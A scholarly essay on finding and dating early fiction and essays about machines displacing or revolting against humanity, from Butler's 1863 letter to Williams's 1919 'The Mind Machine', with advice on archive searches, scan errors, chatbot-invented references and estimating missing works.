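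Other people's lists are worth checking even when they cover a different subject. Taylor and Dorin's 2020 book missed Karinthy's 1916 novel, which could have been found without an archive or any knowledge of Hungarian. The novel had been available in English since 1965, and *Radium-Age Robots* (Glenn 2010), a list of early robot fiction on the website HiLobrow, had included it among the ten most compelling works of its kind.

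References, like the one to Richard Thornton's supposed remark of 1847, are only leads until someone opens the original.

### Choosing search words

Digitised newspapers, magazines and books come last because they are the largest and least organised source, and because a search finds only the words typed in. Those must be words that a writer at the time could have used.

The obvious search term, "robot", is useless for finding texts from before 1920, because the word then had a different meaning. English writers were using it for forced labour in Central Europe by 1839, according to *robot / android*, an article on the site Wordorigins. The modern sense comes from Čapek's play. Dictionaries dated that sense to 1922 until Shapiro (2021), in *Antedating of "Robot"*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, pointed out that the 1920 Czech edition has an English subtitle, *Rossum's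 Universal Robots*. Internet Archive (2021) reported that a scan of the title page had been in its own collection, "hiding in plain sight". It said the discovery moved the date back three years, but Shapiro's dates give two.

The word "android" appeared in English as "androides" in 1727, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Androids*, in a passage about the medieval alchemist Albertus Magnus and his supposed attempts to make an artificial man. Searching eighteenth-century texts for the word mostly turns up clockwork figures that played the flute or imitated other human movements, and hardly any of these threatened society. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is useful for choosing search terms because it dates the first known uses of words and can sort them chronologically.

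Some useful terms for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries are these:

| English | French | German | Czech | Hungarian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| automaton | automate | Automat | automat | automata | автомат |
| thinking machine | machine pensante | denkende Maschine | myslící stroj | gondolkodó gép | мыслящая машина |
| mechanical brain | cerveau mécanique | mechanisches Gehirn | mechanický mozek | mechanikus agy | механический мозг |
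| revolt of the machines | révolte des machines | Aufstand der Maschinen | vzpoura strojů | gépek lázadása | восстание машин |

Searching only for the exact phrases in the table would miss many texts. Czech, Hungarian and Russian words change their endings with their role in the sentence, so it is better to search for a stem, such as *stroj* for "machine" in Czech. Russian spelling changed in 1918, so a search in modern spelling may not find "revolt of the machines" in its earlier form, *возстаніе машинъ*. Texts may also use a synonym for "revolt", as the English title of Bryusov's story does with "mutiny".

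Many relevant texts have none of these terms in their titles. Examples are Grove's novel *The Wreck of a World* and "The Discontented Machine" (1894), a story by the American journalist Adeline Knapp about a shoe-factory machine that demands wages. So it helps to search for words that describe the plot as well as for these terms. If the archive allows searches for words near each other, searching for "machines" near "masters", "slaves" or "supplant" should find stories whose authors had no special term for a thinking machine.

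The note of where the search went should record the archive, the words, the range of years and the day.

### Misread scans and invented references

An archive search runs on text that software has extracted from page images, including the software's mistakes. The software may read "rn" as "m", split "automaton" where it was hyphenated at the end of a line, or run two newspaper columns together so that a phrase disappears. In old German type, the letter *s* often looks like an *f*, which turns *Maschine* into *Mafchine*.

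The best way to find out how much a search of an archive misses is to search for text known to be there. Taylor and Dorin link to scans of two letters by Butler, from June 1863 and July 1865, on Papers Past, a site of digitised New Zealand newspapers. Someone planning to search the site could copy ten short phrases by eye from newspaper pages of the same age and count how many the search finds. If it finds seven, a search for any one phrase probably misses about 30% of its appearances on similar pages. If a text contains two of the phrases searched for, and the errors are independent, the chance of missing both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The true figure will be higher, because errors cluster on faded and badly printed pages.

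False finds are easier to deal with than missed texts. The page image shows whether the word is there, and the title page or masthead shows whether the catalogue has the right year. The second check would have shown that the catalogue had the wrong year for the volume of *Sulamith* that briefly seemed to contain the earliest account of the Prague golem.

Bibliographers were dealing with non-existent books, which they call ghost titles, long before chatbots. The SF Encyclopedia still warns researchers to separate them from real books. Chatbots have made the problem worse because they can produce a convincing author, title, magazine and month for a story that nobody wrote. In an invented example, a chatbot cites "The Brass Parliament" by E. H. Calloway, from *Pearson's Magazine* for March 1898. The reference looks reasonable because the magazine existed then. A researcher can check that issue's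 table of contents and, if the story isn't there, the index for the whole year, since genuine references often get the month wrong.

If the story isn't there either, it stays off the chronology until someone produces a page. Asking a second chatbot doesn't help much, because it may have been trained on the same texts as the first or may find a web page where somebody has posted the first one's answer. Chatbots are useful for suggesting leads, especially in languages the researcher can't read, as long as the researcher uses a scan or a printed copy to confirm that the text exists.

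### Which texts are easiest to find

Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, and their results reflect this. Of the five works of fiction they discuss from 1900 to 1933, only Čapek's play was not written in English. *Radium Age AI* (Glenn, 2022), a later list on the same website, describes 14 works from those years, and only Karinthy's was not in English. But in the robot list of 2010, 17 of the 51 works of fiction from 1904 to 1933 were in other languages, mostly French. Ten of those 17 are by the French adventure writer Jean de La Hire, so one prolific novelist can change a language's apparent share.

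Translation strongly affects which texts English-speaking compilers find. "The Revolt of the Machines", by the French writer Émile Goudeau, appeared in 2014 in a collection of that name, which Fantastic Fiction's *The Revolt of the Machines* describes as eight stories written between 1865 and 1918. Author Wars' *The Revolt of the Machines* lists three more English-language anthologies that had included Goudeau's story by 2020. Someone who compiled a list from English anthologies in 2013 would probably have missed the story, while someone doing the same in 2021 could have found it in any of four books, even though it had become no more important.

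Many of the publications that Bleiler described survive in only a handful of copies, according to Osiander, so others have presumably disappeared altogether. Cheap magazines and pamphlets are more likely to have been lost than hardback novels by famous authors. No catalogue can correct for these losses, though old reviews and advertisements sometimes show that a lost text existed.

### Estimating the number of missing works

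Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a fifth of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, can also be used to estimate the number of stories, with two lists of stories in place of the two catches.

The five works in Taylor and Dorin's survey are Forster's story, Čapek's play, S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) and Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933). Glenn's AI list includes the same stories by Forster, Wright and Campbell. Manning is on both lists, but with different stories, so that isn't a match.

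If Glenn's 14 are a fair sample of all the works there are, they should include the same share of Taylor and Dorin's five as they do of the total, which we can call N. So 3/5 = 14/N, which gives

N = 5 × 14 / 3 ≈ 23.

This formula tends to overshoot when the numbers are small, and it fails completely if the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds one to each count and takes one off at the end:

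N = (5 + 1) × (14 + 1) / (3 + 1) − 1 = 21.5.

The two lists together contain 5 + 14 − 3 = 16 different works, so the Chapman estimate suggests that five or six more are missing from both.

The estimate depends heavily on a few matches. If we had matched authors instead of stories, Manning would have counted as a fourth match and the estimate would have dropped to 17. With only two matches, it would have been 29. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 5, so even if the method's assumptions held, a total anywhere from 16 to the low thirties would be plausible.

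The assumptions don't hold, though. The method treats a work missing from a list as one the compiler didn't find, but compilers also leave out works they know. Glenn left *R.U.R.* off the AI list despite including it in the robot list twelve years earlier. Compilers also use different criteria. Taylor and Dorin looked for machines that reproduce and evolve, while Glenn looked for machines that imitate human intelligence. These differences reduce the overlap between lists and raise the estimate of how many works are missing.

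Fame and shared sources have the opposite effect, because they add matches between lists and so make the estimated total too low. Everyone who writes about this subject is likely to know Forster's story, so it appears on many lists, while an obscure story may appear on none. Compilers who rely on the same reference book will also find the same stories and miss the same ones. Glenn credits Bleiler's *Early Years* for help with the research, though Taylor and Dorin's paper doesn't cite Bleiler.

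The Chapman estimate jumps from 21.5 to 103 when the robot list replaces Glenn's AI list. Only two of Taylor and Dorin's five works, Čapek's play and Wright's story, are among the 51 on the robot list. That list includes surgically altered humans and a crime-fighter with an artificial heart, so it samples a much wider kind of fiction. Together, the three lists already name 60 different works, nearly three times the first estimate. None of these figures is limited to descriptions of AI-driven catastrophe. Glenn's AI list, for example, includes Keller's nursemaid and an automated apartment that annoys a guest, neither of which harms society.

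A better test is to take a new list and count how many of its works are already among the 16. SF Encyclopedia's *Robots* lists four works from 1904 to 1933, and two of them are. Treating this list as another catch gives a Chapman estimate of about 27, reasonably close to the first one. But *Hugo's Robots*, a blog survey of magazines that Hugo Gernsback published, overlaps much less. Of the first 19 stories it describes in detail, all from 1928 to 1931, only Keller's is among the 16. In several of the others, robots are only part of the setting. In at least one, though, John Scott Campbell's "The Infinite Brain" (1930), an artificial mind destroys New York and whole armies while trying to take over the world. That story passes all four tests, and it is not on Taylor and Dorin's list or either of Glenn's.

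The two checks are consistent if compilers have found most of the well-known works but few of the obscure magazine stories. In that case, an estimate in the twenties is believable for the fiction that reference books tend to mention, but much too low for all the fiction that was printed.

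## Letters, essays and novels, 1863 to 1896

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained how living things could change through variation and natural selection, without a designer. If machines also varied and bred, they might develop in ways that nobody intended.

The botanist Asa Gray came close to this thought in a review of Darwin's book for *The Atlantic* in July 1860. Gray wrote that people alter their boats from time to time, and that if boats could have offspring, the offspring would inherit the alterations, until one original boat had given rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop. Taylor and Dorin, in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their 2020 book, call this perhaps the first published comparison between biological evolution and the evolution of technology. Gray was only explaining natural selection, and he described no harm from the boats. The book version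 of 1861 added "Like begets like" to the start of the sentence, which makes it clearer that boats are producing boats, so a quotation that includes those words dates from 1861 rather than 1860.

### Butler's letter of 1863

*The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed Samuel Butler's letter "Darwin among the Machines" on 13 June 1863, when he was 27 and running a sheep station in New Zealand. The full text is in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of his journalism.

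Butler begins by arguing that machinery has developed far faster than any plant or animal, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. He proposes to treat machines as a new kingdom of life, which grew out of the animal kingdom as animals grew out of plants. People keep the machines that are useful to them, which he treats as the counterpart of natural selection. He suggests that clocks may die out like the early reptiles and leave the watch as their only descendant.

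He then asks what sort of creature will succeed humans as the ruler of the earth, and answers that we are making our own successors. Every day, he writes, people give machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will be to them what intellect has been to us. He predicts that in the course of ages we will be the inferior race, and morally inferior too, because machines will feel no jealousy, greed or guilt.

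Butler expects that people will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thinks the machines will be kind masters, because they will need us to feed them, repair them and build new ones until they can reproduce by themselves. He thinks that day is remote, though people are working towards it and would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". Meanwhile, more people spend their lives tending machines each day, so he concludes that machines will eventually be supreme.

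Butler ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" against machines. He says people should destroy every machine, without exception, and return to humanity's primitive condition. He adds that if this is impossible, we are already slaves to the machines.

Butler's ending doesn't follow very well from the middle, where he says that people will probably be better off under the machines than they are now and that the interests of the two races are inseparable. The only harm left is the loss of supremacy and freedom, so it is unclear what the war would be for. His reply to the practical objection is also too convenient, because he counts both destroying the machines and failing to destroy them as support for his view.

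Modern retellings tend to remove this tension. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* gives "hostile creatures" as Butler's answer to the question of what will succeed us. Nothing in the letter supports that, since the machines are calm and kindly throughout and people are supposed to declare the war.

Butler's letter passes the four tests. People make the machines, the machines act for themselves, and the result affects the whole species. Butler calls that result "mischief" and "bondage", so the text also states a harm. A reader who thinks well-treated pets suffer no harm would fail the letter on scale and cause.

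### The day, the pseudonym and the reprints

The date of the issue gives the exact day of publication, but only the latest possible date for the writing. *The Press* could take weeks to print a letter. Another by Butler, dated 17 May, appeared on 22 June 1863. He also mentions in a footnote that a friend saw "Darwin among the Machines" in manuscript. The earliest possible date depends on when he read Darwin's book, which he recalled in *Unconscious Memory* (1880) getting in 1860 or 1861. Butler therefore wrote the letter between 1860 and June 1863, most likely in the last few months of that period.

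Butler signed the letter "Cellarius". His *Preface to the Revised Edition* of *Erewhon* (1901) proves that he wrote it, because there he claimed the article and gave its title, signature, newspaper and date. Primrose (1960), in *Buller Ami Mesopotamia*, a letter to *The Press*, explained the name as a Latin form of "Butler". (The title is almost certainly the archive software's misreading of "Butler and Mesopotamia", Mesopotamia being Butler's sheep station.) The pun is weak evidence of authorship, since Cellarius is also a real surname.

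That preface is less reliable about a second article on machines, which Butler remembered as appearing in *The Press* "shortly after the first". When Primrose asked about it in 1960, the newspaper's editor pointed to a letter of 15 September 1863, "From Our Mad Correspondent", which a biographical study had attributed to Butler. The letter's date fits Butler's account, but its content does not. Butler said that the second article looked at machines from a different point of view and became the end of Chapter XXV of *Erewhon*. That description matches "Lucubratio Ebria", published on 29 July 1865, more than two years after the first article. In *Unconscious Memory* he was also vague about his first piece on Darwin, placing it in "1861 or 1862" when the issue is dated 20 December 1862. Authors remember what they wrote better than when they wrote it, so the date on an issue should take precedence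 over an author's memory.

The pseudonym doesn't affect the date, since a text can be dated exactly even if its author is unknown. It does affect searching, because an index made from the newspaper will list "Cellarius" and not "Butler".

Reprints can also omit or alter text. *The Press* reprinted the letter on 5 December 1935, introducing it as "the text of the article". But the 1935 version omits a passage between the question about humanity's successor and the horses and dogs. That passage includes the statement that we are creating our own successors and the phrase about "self-acting power", which is the letter's best evidence for the autonomy test. Elsewhere, Butler's "We shall find it impossible to refrain from asking ourselves" has become "We shall refrain from asking ourselves". Either a printer or the archive's software dropped four words, which reversed the meaning.

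A catalogue can also list a reprint under the date of the original. Cambridge University Library's catalogue lists a printed copy of the letter, dated 13 June 1863, among Darwin's papers. At least some of its pages come from *The Note-Books of Samuel Butler*, first published in 1912, thirty years after Darwin's death. The date is correct for Butler's text, but the entry isn't evidence that Darwin owned the newspaper or read the letter.

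### Butler against Butler

Butler returned to England in 1864 and sent "Lucubratio Ebria" back to New Zealand. The title means roughly "drunken night-thoughts", and the article opens with a glass of hot whisky. Butler then attacks his own letter of 1863 without saying that he wrote it. He writes that it is a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent" in treating machines as animals and expecting them to triumph over mankind.

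In his new view, a machine is an extra limb. The ancestors of humans picked up sticks, which changed how they walked and what they could handle, and so how they thought. He describes an umbrella as an organ that people grow in wet weather, and a railway train as a giant's foot that five hundred people can own at once. The important differences among people are then between the rich, who have many limbs, and the poor, who have few. He calls the Rothschilds, a banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world has seen.

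If Butler is right that machines are like limbs, the idea of a machine takeover makes no sense. But he argues for this mainly from tools that somebody holds, wears or sits in. His earlier letter depended on machines that regulate themselves, and he doesn't explain why such a machine would remain a limb. The disagreement is about whose purposes a self-regulating machine serves, which neither article settles.

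Butler had also enlarged the original letter into an essay, "The Mechanical Creation", which a London paper, *The Reasoner*, printed on 1 July 1865. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he wrote "Lucubratio Ebria" first, although it appeared four weeks later. Anyone using the publication dates to trace how Butler changed his mind would therefore put the two essays in the wrong order.

The longest version is in Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a traveller who finds a hidden country where people have abolished machinery. The traveller translates the tract that persuaded them, "The Book of the Machines". The tract begins with the young earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust. A visitor then would have seen no sign of life and might have declared that consciousness could never arise there. Consciousness did arise, so the tract argues that later machines may become conscious even though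 existing ones are not.

The tract also fixes a weakness in the 1863 letter, whose argument required steam engines to produce offspring of their own. Its author argues that machines already reproduce as a group, because other machines make nearly all of them. Flowers depend on bees to carry their pollen, yet nobody says that flowers have no reproductive system. People help machines reproduce in a similar way, and do it for money. Taylor and Dorin emphasise that economics drives this process, since owners profit from better machines and keep paying for improvements.

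In *Erewhon*, the machines do harm people. The tract describes them as preying on our preference for material over spiritual interests. It also predicts that machines will make the strong and the weak so equal in power that natural selection stops maintaining human bodies, which then degenerate. The Erewhonians believe this and fight a civil war over it. The winners destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Near the end of the tract's chapters, Butler includes a rival writer who thinks machines are limbs, so the book contains both sides of his disagreement with himself.

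Butler published *Erewhon* anonymously in the last days of March 1872, after leaving a manuscript with another publisher on 1 May 1871. Many readers took it for a sequel to Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), and sales fell by 90 percent two months later when they learned who had written it. For an anonymous work, the chronology should therefore keep the date of the first anonymous printing and record separately when the author's name came out.

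The other rule is that each passage in a revised book takes the date of the earliest edition that contains it, so dating a passage requires checking that edition. Butler added about sixty pages to *Erewhon* in 1901, largely to renew the copyright, and tried to make the additions blend in. A passage quoted from the 1901 text may therefore have first appeared 29 years after the novel.

### Was Butler joking?

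Parts of the letter of 1863 are obviously comic. Butler's example of a useless organ in a machine is the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. He had also published opinions he didn't hold earlier that year, when he wrote to *The Press* as "A.M." to criticise his own dialogue about Darwin. He later told Darwin that he had "assumed another character".

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought the chapters on machines made fun of Darwin. In the *Preface to Second Edition* of June 1872, Butler denied this and professed "the most profound admiration" for him. But he did not defend the argument, calling it an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", and he hinted that his target was a different book, which he refused to name. In a letter to Darwin the month before, he had written more bluntly that he first developed the idea for fun, with no serious meaning. He had a motive to play it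 down, since he was apologising to a man he admired, but the preface is consistent with the letter.

There is some evidence on the other side. In *Unconscious Memory*, Butler recalled asking himself whether living things were only very complicated machines. He reasoned that a clockwork mouse fools a cat, so a good enough machine might fool us, and perhaps a person is that kind of machine. He presented this as a real question that troubled him. When he sent "Lucubratio Ebria" to a friend, he wrote that he had deliberated over nearly every sentence and had composed it on tea, not whisky.

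Butler most likely took the resemblance between machines and organisms seriously but did not want anyone to destroy machines. The novelist E. M. Forster admired him for muddling the actual and the impossible until the reader can't tell them apart, which may be why the dispute has lasted. The chronology lists the letter's stance as "joke". This doesn't contradict Jacobs's claim that the letter may be the first published argument for halting technology, because an author can publish an argument without believing it. It would be wrong to add that Butler was campaigning for a halt.

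### Marshall's learning machine

Alfred Marshall's "Ye Machine" is the most technically detailed of these texts and the least alarming. Marshall wanted to know how much of the mind mechanics could explain. He imagined a machine full of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine would join them with a loose band, which would tighten with each repetition until turning one wheel turned the other. In this way, the machine would learn to associate things that happen together. It could also learn from good and bad results. A second layer of wheels, its "Cerebrum", would let it work through future events before acting.

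He then supposed that the machines could reproduce and that those best at finding fuel would run the longest. Natural selection might give their descendants language, cooperation and even sympathy. A very powerful machine might discover laws of nature unknown to people and dig for its own coal where nobody knew there was any.

Marshall describes no harm to anyone, so the paper fails the scale and cause tests. It anticipates, in Merton's sense, the intelligence explosion, because machines make more machines and the later ones are better. He doesn't suggest that the process would speed up or that people would lose control of it.

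"Ye Machine" can be dated only to some time after 27 March 1867. It was the third of four papers Marshall read to his Cambridge club, and he read the first on that day. His few listeners included the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the logician John Venn. The paper wasn't published until 1994, so it could have influenced the novelists of the 1870s and 1880s only if someone who was there described it to others.

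### Eliot's silent planet

George Eliot published her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, in 1879. It is a series of essays by an imaginary scholar, and the second-to-last, "Shadows of the Coming Race", is an argument with a friend called Trost. In *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction*, Monti relates Eliot and Butler to the "Machinery Question", the public debate about machines replacing workers. The connection fits Eliot's essay well because it starts from jobs.

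Trost is an optimist who thinks that machinery will soon relieve people of their most unpleasant work. The narrator wonders whether machines might go on to supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and so need nobody to look after them. Low-skilled workers would lose their jobs first, and eventually so would the cleverest people. With nothing to do, people would weaken until they were "pale, pulpy, and cretinous", and the human race would fade out like a candle flame in sunlight.

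The essay is most original in what it says about consciousness. Butler's tract suggested that machines might become conscious, but Eliot's narrator suspects that they would do better without consciousness, which may contribute nothing while using up energy and causing a fuss. The planet would then be full of beings that carry out operations as delicate as human speech and feel nothing. Their "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions" would take place without anyone there even to enjoy the silence.

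In this essay, machines cause human extinction without intending harm, and nobody declares a war. The essay passes all four tests and the machine test, and is the earliest of these texts in which machines clearly bring about human extinction. Butler's letter had suggested that humans would survive, since his machines would suffer if mankind disappeared.

Eliot's own view is harder to determine, so a cautious entry for her stance is "unclear". When Trost asks where the narrator got such ideas, the narrator replies that they are flying about in the air like germs and that nobody really holds them. Butler privately accused Eliot of copying *Erewhon*, but similarity and a later date are not enough to prove it.

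### The first revolts

In Butler and Eliot, machines win by being useful. French and English novelists of the 1880s added machines that fight.

*Ignis* came out anonymously in Paris in 1883. Lévêque (2024), in *De la consommation à la consomption*, describes it as a savagely ironic novel about industrial capitalism. A British-funded company drills a twelve-kilometre-deep shaft in Ireland to sell heat from the earth's core. When its workers strike, with demands that include free breathable air, the chief engineer buys replacements in Africa. The replacements die in the furnace as they break through, and a manager remarks that they had already given their maximum output.

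The company then builds Industria, a model city where machines called Atmophytes do the work from the basements. Engineers keep improving the machines until they can think and feel. The machines start to grind their parts seditiously, insult citizens and walk in the street. While Parliament debates whether to treat them as friends or crush them, they leave the workshops in crowds, and others join them from the suburbs and the countryside. They cut communications, kill one of the managers and besiege the town hall. As they break down the door, the chief engineer thinks of turning off the electricity, and they stop.

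The rescue ends when one of the city's founders, outraged that men have set themselves up as creators, blows up the shaft and a good part of the globe. A merchant named Burton then wakes to find his house on fire and realizes that he dreamed the whole thing.

The explosion fails the cause test because a man sets it off. That leaves a violent uprising across one city, which has its own parliament and constitution and can reasonably count as a society. The dream doesn't disqualify the story, since a harm that a character only fears is enough, though a stricter judge could object. The story's stance is partly a joke and partly a warning.

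SF Encyclopedia's *Didier de Chousy, Comte* identifies the author as a French nobleman (1834–1895) whose name appeared on a revised edition in 1884. He cut some material for that edition, and a 2009 English translation restored part of it. The revolt can still be dated to 1883 because Lévêque quotes the episode, page by page, from the first edition, printed that year.

The English novelist W. Grove set the revolt across a continent instead of in a city. In *A Mexican Mystery* (1888), a brilliant engineer descended from the Aztec emperor Montezuma builds a locomotive that feeds itself. After his death it turns malign and almost indestructible, and people in the mountains worship it. The danger comes from a single machine, as in Melville's "The Bell-Tower", so the novel does not meet the scale criterion.

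The sequel, *The Wreck of a World*, easily qualifies as a description of AI-driven catastrophe. The locomotive has spread consciousness to engines of all sorts, and they turn on a human race that can't manage without them. By 1950 they have driven people out of the continental United States, and the survivors start again in Hawaii. According to the SF Encyclopedia entry *Grove, William*, the author was Reginald Colebrooke Reade, an architect and surveyor who died in June 1891.

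SF Encyclopedia dates the sequel's publication to 1889, and Taylor dates it to 1890. The difference may arise because Victorian publishers often printed the coming year on books released in the autumn, but until someone finds an advertisement or a dated review, the range is 1889–1890. Taylor also sets the action in 1948, which is compatible with an evacuation complete by 1950. Neither year establishes even the latest date the book could have been written, because novels can be set in the past as well as the future.

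### Two stories with one title

Han Ryner's "The Revolt of the Machines" appeared in the French magazine *L'Art Social* in September 1896. Durdonc, the Great Engineer of Europe, wants to abolish human labour, and the only task left is making machines. He builds a locomotive, the Jeanne, that can give birth on its own. When he takes away its child, the Jeannette, the Jeanne searches for it along the railways. For eight days the locomotives of Europe abandon their trains to help, while people hide.

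Millions of engines surround Durdonc's palace, and its cannons turn to join them. He admits dissecting the Jeannette, and the Jeanne crushes him and cries that it has killed God. The other machines fear what might follow, which one of them calls "anarchy", and go back to work.

The two English versions differ over the terms on which the machines submit. In Michael Shreve's translation, they submit in return for an apparent satisfaction that they will slyly obtain some time later, which leaves the danger unresolved. In Shawn Wilbur's, they receive a concession that people then quietly take back, which makes them cheated workers. Wilbur's ending fits the rest of the story better, since the Jeanne's speeches are about wages and tyrants, but settling the question requires checking the French text. Both endings support "allegory" as the stance. Scale is disputable, because Durdonc is the only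 person who dies, though the stoppage affects all of Europe.

Wilbur also notes that the story was signed "Henri Ner" in 1896. A search of that year's magazines for "Han Ryner" could therefore miss it. The safest search uses every name an author is known to have used, together with the title in the original language.

Émile Goudeau's story has the same English title, but its date is much less certain. Modern listings give only reprint dates. The 2014 anthology covers stories from as early as 1865, according to FictionDB's description, and Goudeau, a Paris poet, died in 1906. That dates the writing to between 1865 and 1906, a range that overlaps with every novel and story in this group, so the ordering rule can't place it before or after any of them.

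Narrowing the date range requires finding the first French printing. The notes by Brian Stableford, who translated the 2014 volume, are the natural place to look for a magazine and year. The next step is to search digitised French periodicals for "La Révolte des machines" together with Goudeau's name, because Ryner also used the title and Author Wars lists a work of the same name by Romain Rolland.

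### The earliest argument and the earliest revolt

| Text | Written or delivered | First published | Passes all four tests? | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, "Darwin among the Machines" | 1860–1863 | 13 June 1863 | yes, if losing supremacy is a harm | joke |
| Butler, "Lucubratio Ebria" | by July 1865 | 29 July 1865 | no (machines are limbs) | unclear |
| Marshall, "Ye Machine" | after 27 March 1867 | 1994 | no (no harm) | thought experiment |
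| Butler, *Erewhon* | mostly by May 1871 | end of March 1872 | yes | joke |
| Eliot, "Shadows of the Coming Race" | by 1879 | 1879 | yes | unclear |
| De Chousy, *Ignis* | by 1883 | 1883 | yes, if a city is a society | joke and warning |
| Grove, *A Mexican Mystery* | by 1888 | 1888 | no (one machine) | unclear |
| Grove, *The Wreck of a World* | by 1890 | 1889 or 1890 | yes | unclear |
| Ryner, "The Revolt of the Machines" | by September 1896 | September 1896 | disputed (scale) | allegory |
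| Goudeau, "The Revolt of the Machines" | 1865–1906 | not established | open | open |

Butler's letter of 13 June 1863 is the earliest known printed argument that machines will displace humanity. It is the earliest known description of AI-driven catastrophe only if the machine test applies, which excludes *Frankenstein*, and if losing supremacy counts as a harm. If only physical damage counts, the earliest is Butler's *Erewhon*, and if only extinction counts, it is Eliot's essay. Marshall is not a candidate under any of these definitions because he predicted no harm.

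*Ignis*, from 1883, is the earliest securely dated story of a general revolt, in which many machines rise together against people. Someone who excludes dreams, or who considers one city too small a scale, would choose *The Wreck of a World* instead. Goudeau's story could still change either choice. It would replace *Ignis* if it dates from before 1883 and its machines do harm on the right scale.

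## Plays and magazine stories, 1899 to 1953

Between 1899 and 1953, most new stories about machines turning on people came out in magazines, though the most famous one was a play. Magazine stories and plays are harder to date than books. A magazine usually goes on sale before the date on its cover, and its stories may reappear years later under other titles. A play has a date of first performance as well as a date of printing.

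### "Moxon's Master", in which one man dies

Discussions of early AI fiction often include "Moxon's Master", by the American writer Ambrose Bierce. Moxon, an inventor, tells the narrator that machines can think. The narrator leaves, then returns to find Moxon playing chess with an automaton. Moxon wins, and the automaton kills him.

Bierce's story does have a claim to be an early one about artificial intelligence. Library of America (2018) quotes the critic S. T. Joshi making this claim, and describes the Turk, a hoax in the story's background. The Turk was a supposed chess machine that toured Europe and America with a human player hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe, who saw it in 1835, argued that a real machine would always win. Bierce's machine loses, and that seems to be why Moxon dies.

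But the story fails the scale test, because only one man is killed. It also isn't the first story in which a machine kills its maker, since Melville's mechanical bell-ringer did so in 1855. In the 1980s and 1990s, several scholars proposed that there was no robot in the room and that a jealous mistress or Moxon's assistant killed him. If they were right, the story would fail the autonomy test too. The science-fiction writer Damon Knight replied satirically by accusing the dentist of Moxon's brother, on the grounds that Bierce mentions neither man.

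The *San Francisco Examiner* printed the story on 16 April 1899. According to Author Wars' *A Night at Moxon's*, the story first appeared under that same title and became "Moxon's Master" in 1910, when Bierce added it to a new edition of his collection *Can Such Things Be?* Author Wars has misdated other stories, so the original title needs checking against the newspaper page. If that title is right, a search of 1899 newspapers for "Moxon's Master" will miss the story. The bookseller Buscalibre wrongly gives 1893 as the year of first publication, probably because the collection's first edition came out that year, without this story. As with the additions to *Erewhon*, the date has to come from the earliest printing that contains the text.

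### "The Machine Stops"

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), people live alone in small underground rooms shaped like the cells of a beehive. The Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation, and they hardly ever leave. Forster describes Vashti, the main character, as a "swaddled lump of flesh". Her son Kuno visits the surface, which embarrasses her.

The disaster begins with small faults. The music develops odd noises and the bathwater starts to smell. People complain, then get used to it. The Machine's mending apparatus, which is supposed to fix such faults, has itself broken down, and nobody alive understands the Machine well enough to repair it. The beds stop appearing, then the light and air fail, and the people underground die. Kuno tells his mother that others are still living on the surface.

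The Machine doesn't want anything and never rebels, so the harm comes only from what it stops doing. It passes the autonomy test because it repairs itself and, as Taylor and Dorin mention, grows new tubes and even "nerve-centres" without anyone steering it. This is the most debatable of the tests, since the Machine has no plans of its own.

*The Oxford and Cambridge Review* published the story in its November 1909 issue. A blog post is headlined *Nov. 1, 1909*, but its text mentions only the November issue. Software that requires a full date often fills in the first of the month, so the "1" is weak evidence for the exact day. The chronology should keep "November 1909".

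In Karinthy's 1916 novel *Voyage to Faremido*, Gulliver reaches a planet of gentle, musical machines that regard organic life as a disease of matter. They are pleased that the First World War seems likely to exterminate humanity. The novel fails the cause test because people, not the machines, are fighting the war. It also appears to fail the maker test because, as Glenn points out, the machines' origin is never revealed.

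### "The Mind Machine"

Michael Williams's "The Mind Machine" appeared in the American magazine *All-Story Weekly* on 29 March 1919. The story is set after the war, when a company called International Power and Mechanical controls machinery all over the world. Its employees start turning up dead, and Dr. Evans, an old inventor, knows why. Years earlier he built a machine that could think and therefore command other machines. The Inner Circle, a revolutionary group he belonged to, planned to use such machines to seize the company from within.

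The last chapter is online as Williams (2026), *The Mind Machine (5)*, but the story dates from 1919. By this point the machines have shattered South America. Evans takes the narrator and his chief down to a vast hall of dynamos because he thinks they will believe him more easily there. Before he can finish explaining, the dynamos race, flames leap out and kill the workmen, and Evans shouts that the mind machine has thrown off the Inner Circle and passed its will to all the other machines.

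The revolt is worldwide. Trains and elevators destroy themselves with the passengers inside. Great guns fire on the cities they were built to protect, loaded by men whom the machines seem to have hypnotised. The telegraph and wireless keep working for a while, which only spreads the terror. Survivors flee to the mountains and live like cave dwellers, without even simple mechanisms. According to Evans, the machine wants to stop being a slave and to crush its creators.

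The machines take over the cities but do not keep them. Scouts later find the cities in ruins and the trains rusting, and the narrator repeats a rumour that the machines went mad and smashed one another. Glenn's summary includes the takeover but leaves out this ending, which matters in deciding whether the story describes a lasting takeover.

"The Mind Machine" passes all four tests and the machine test. The introduction to the online version is too generous in calling it the work "generally considered" the first to describe a dystopia brought about by a rogue artificial intelligence. In Grove's *The Wreck of a World*, published some thirty years earlier, conscious engines drive people out of the continental United States. The claim is more likely to hold if it means one artificial mind that gives orders to all other machines, since Grove's locomotive makes the other engines conscious but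 doesn't command them.

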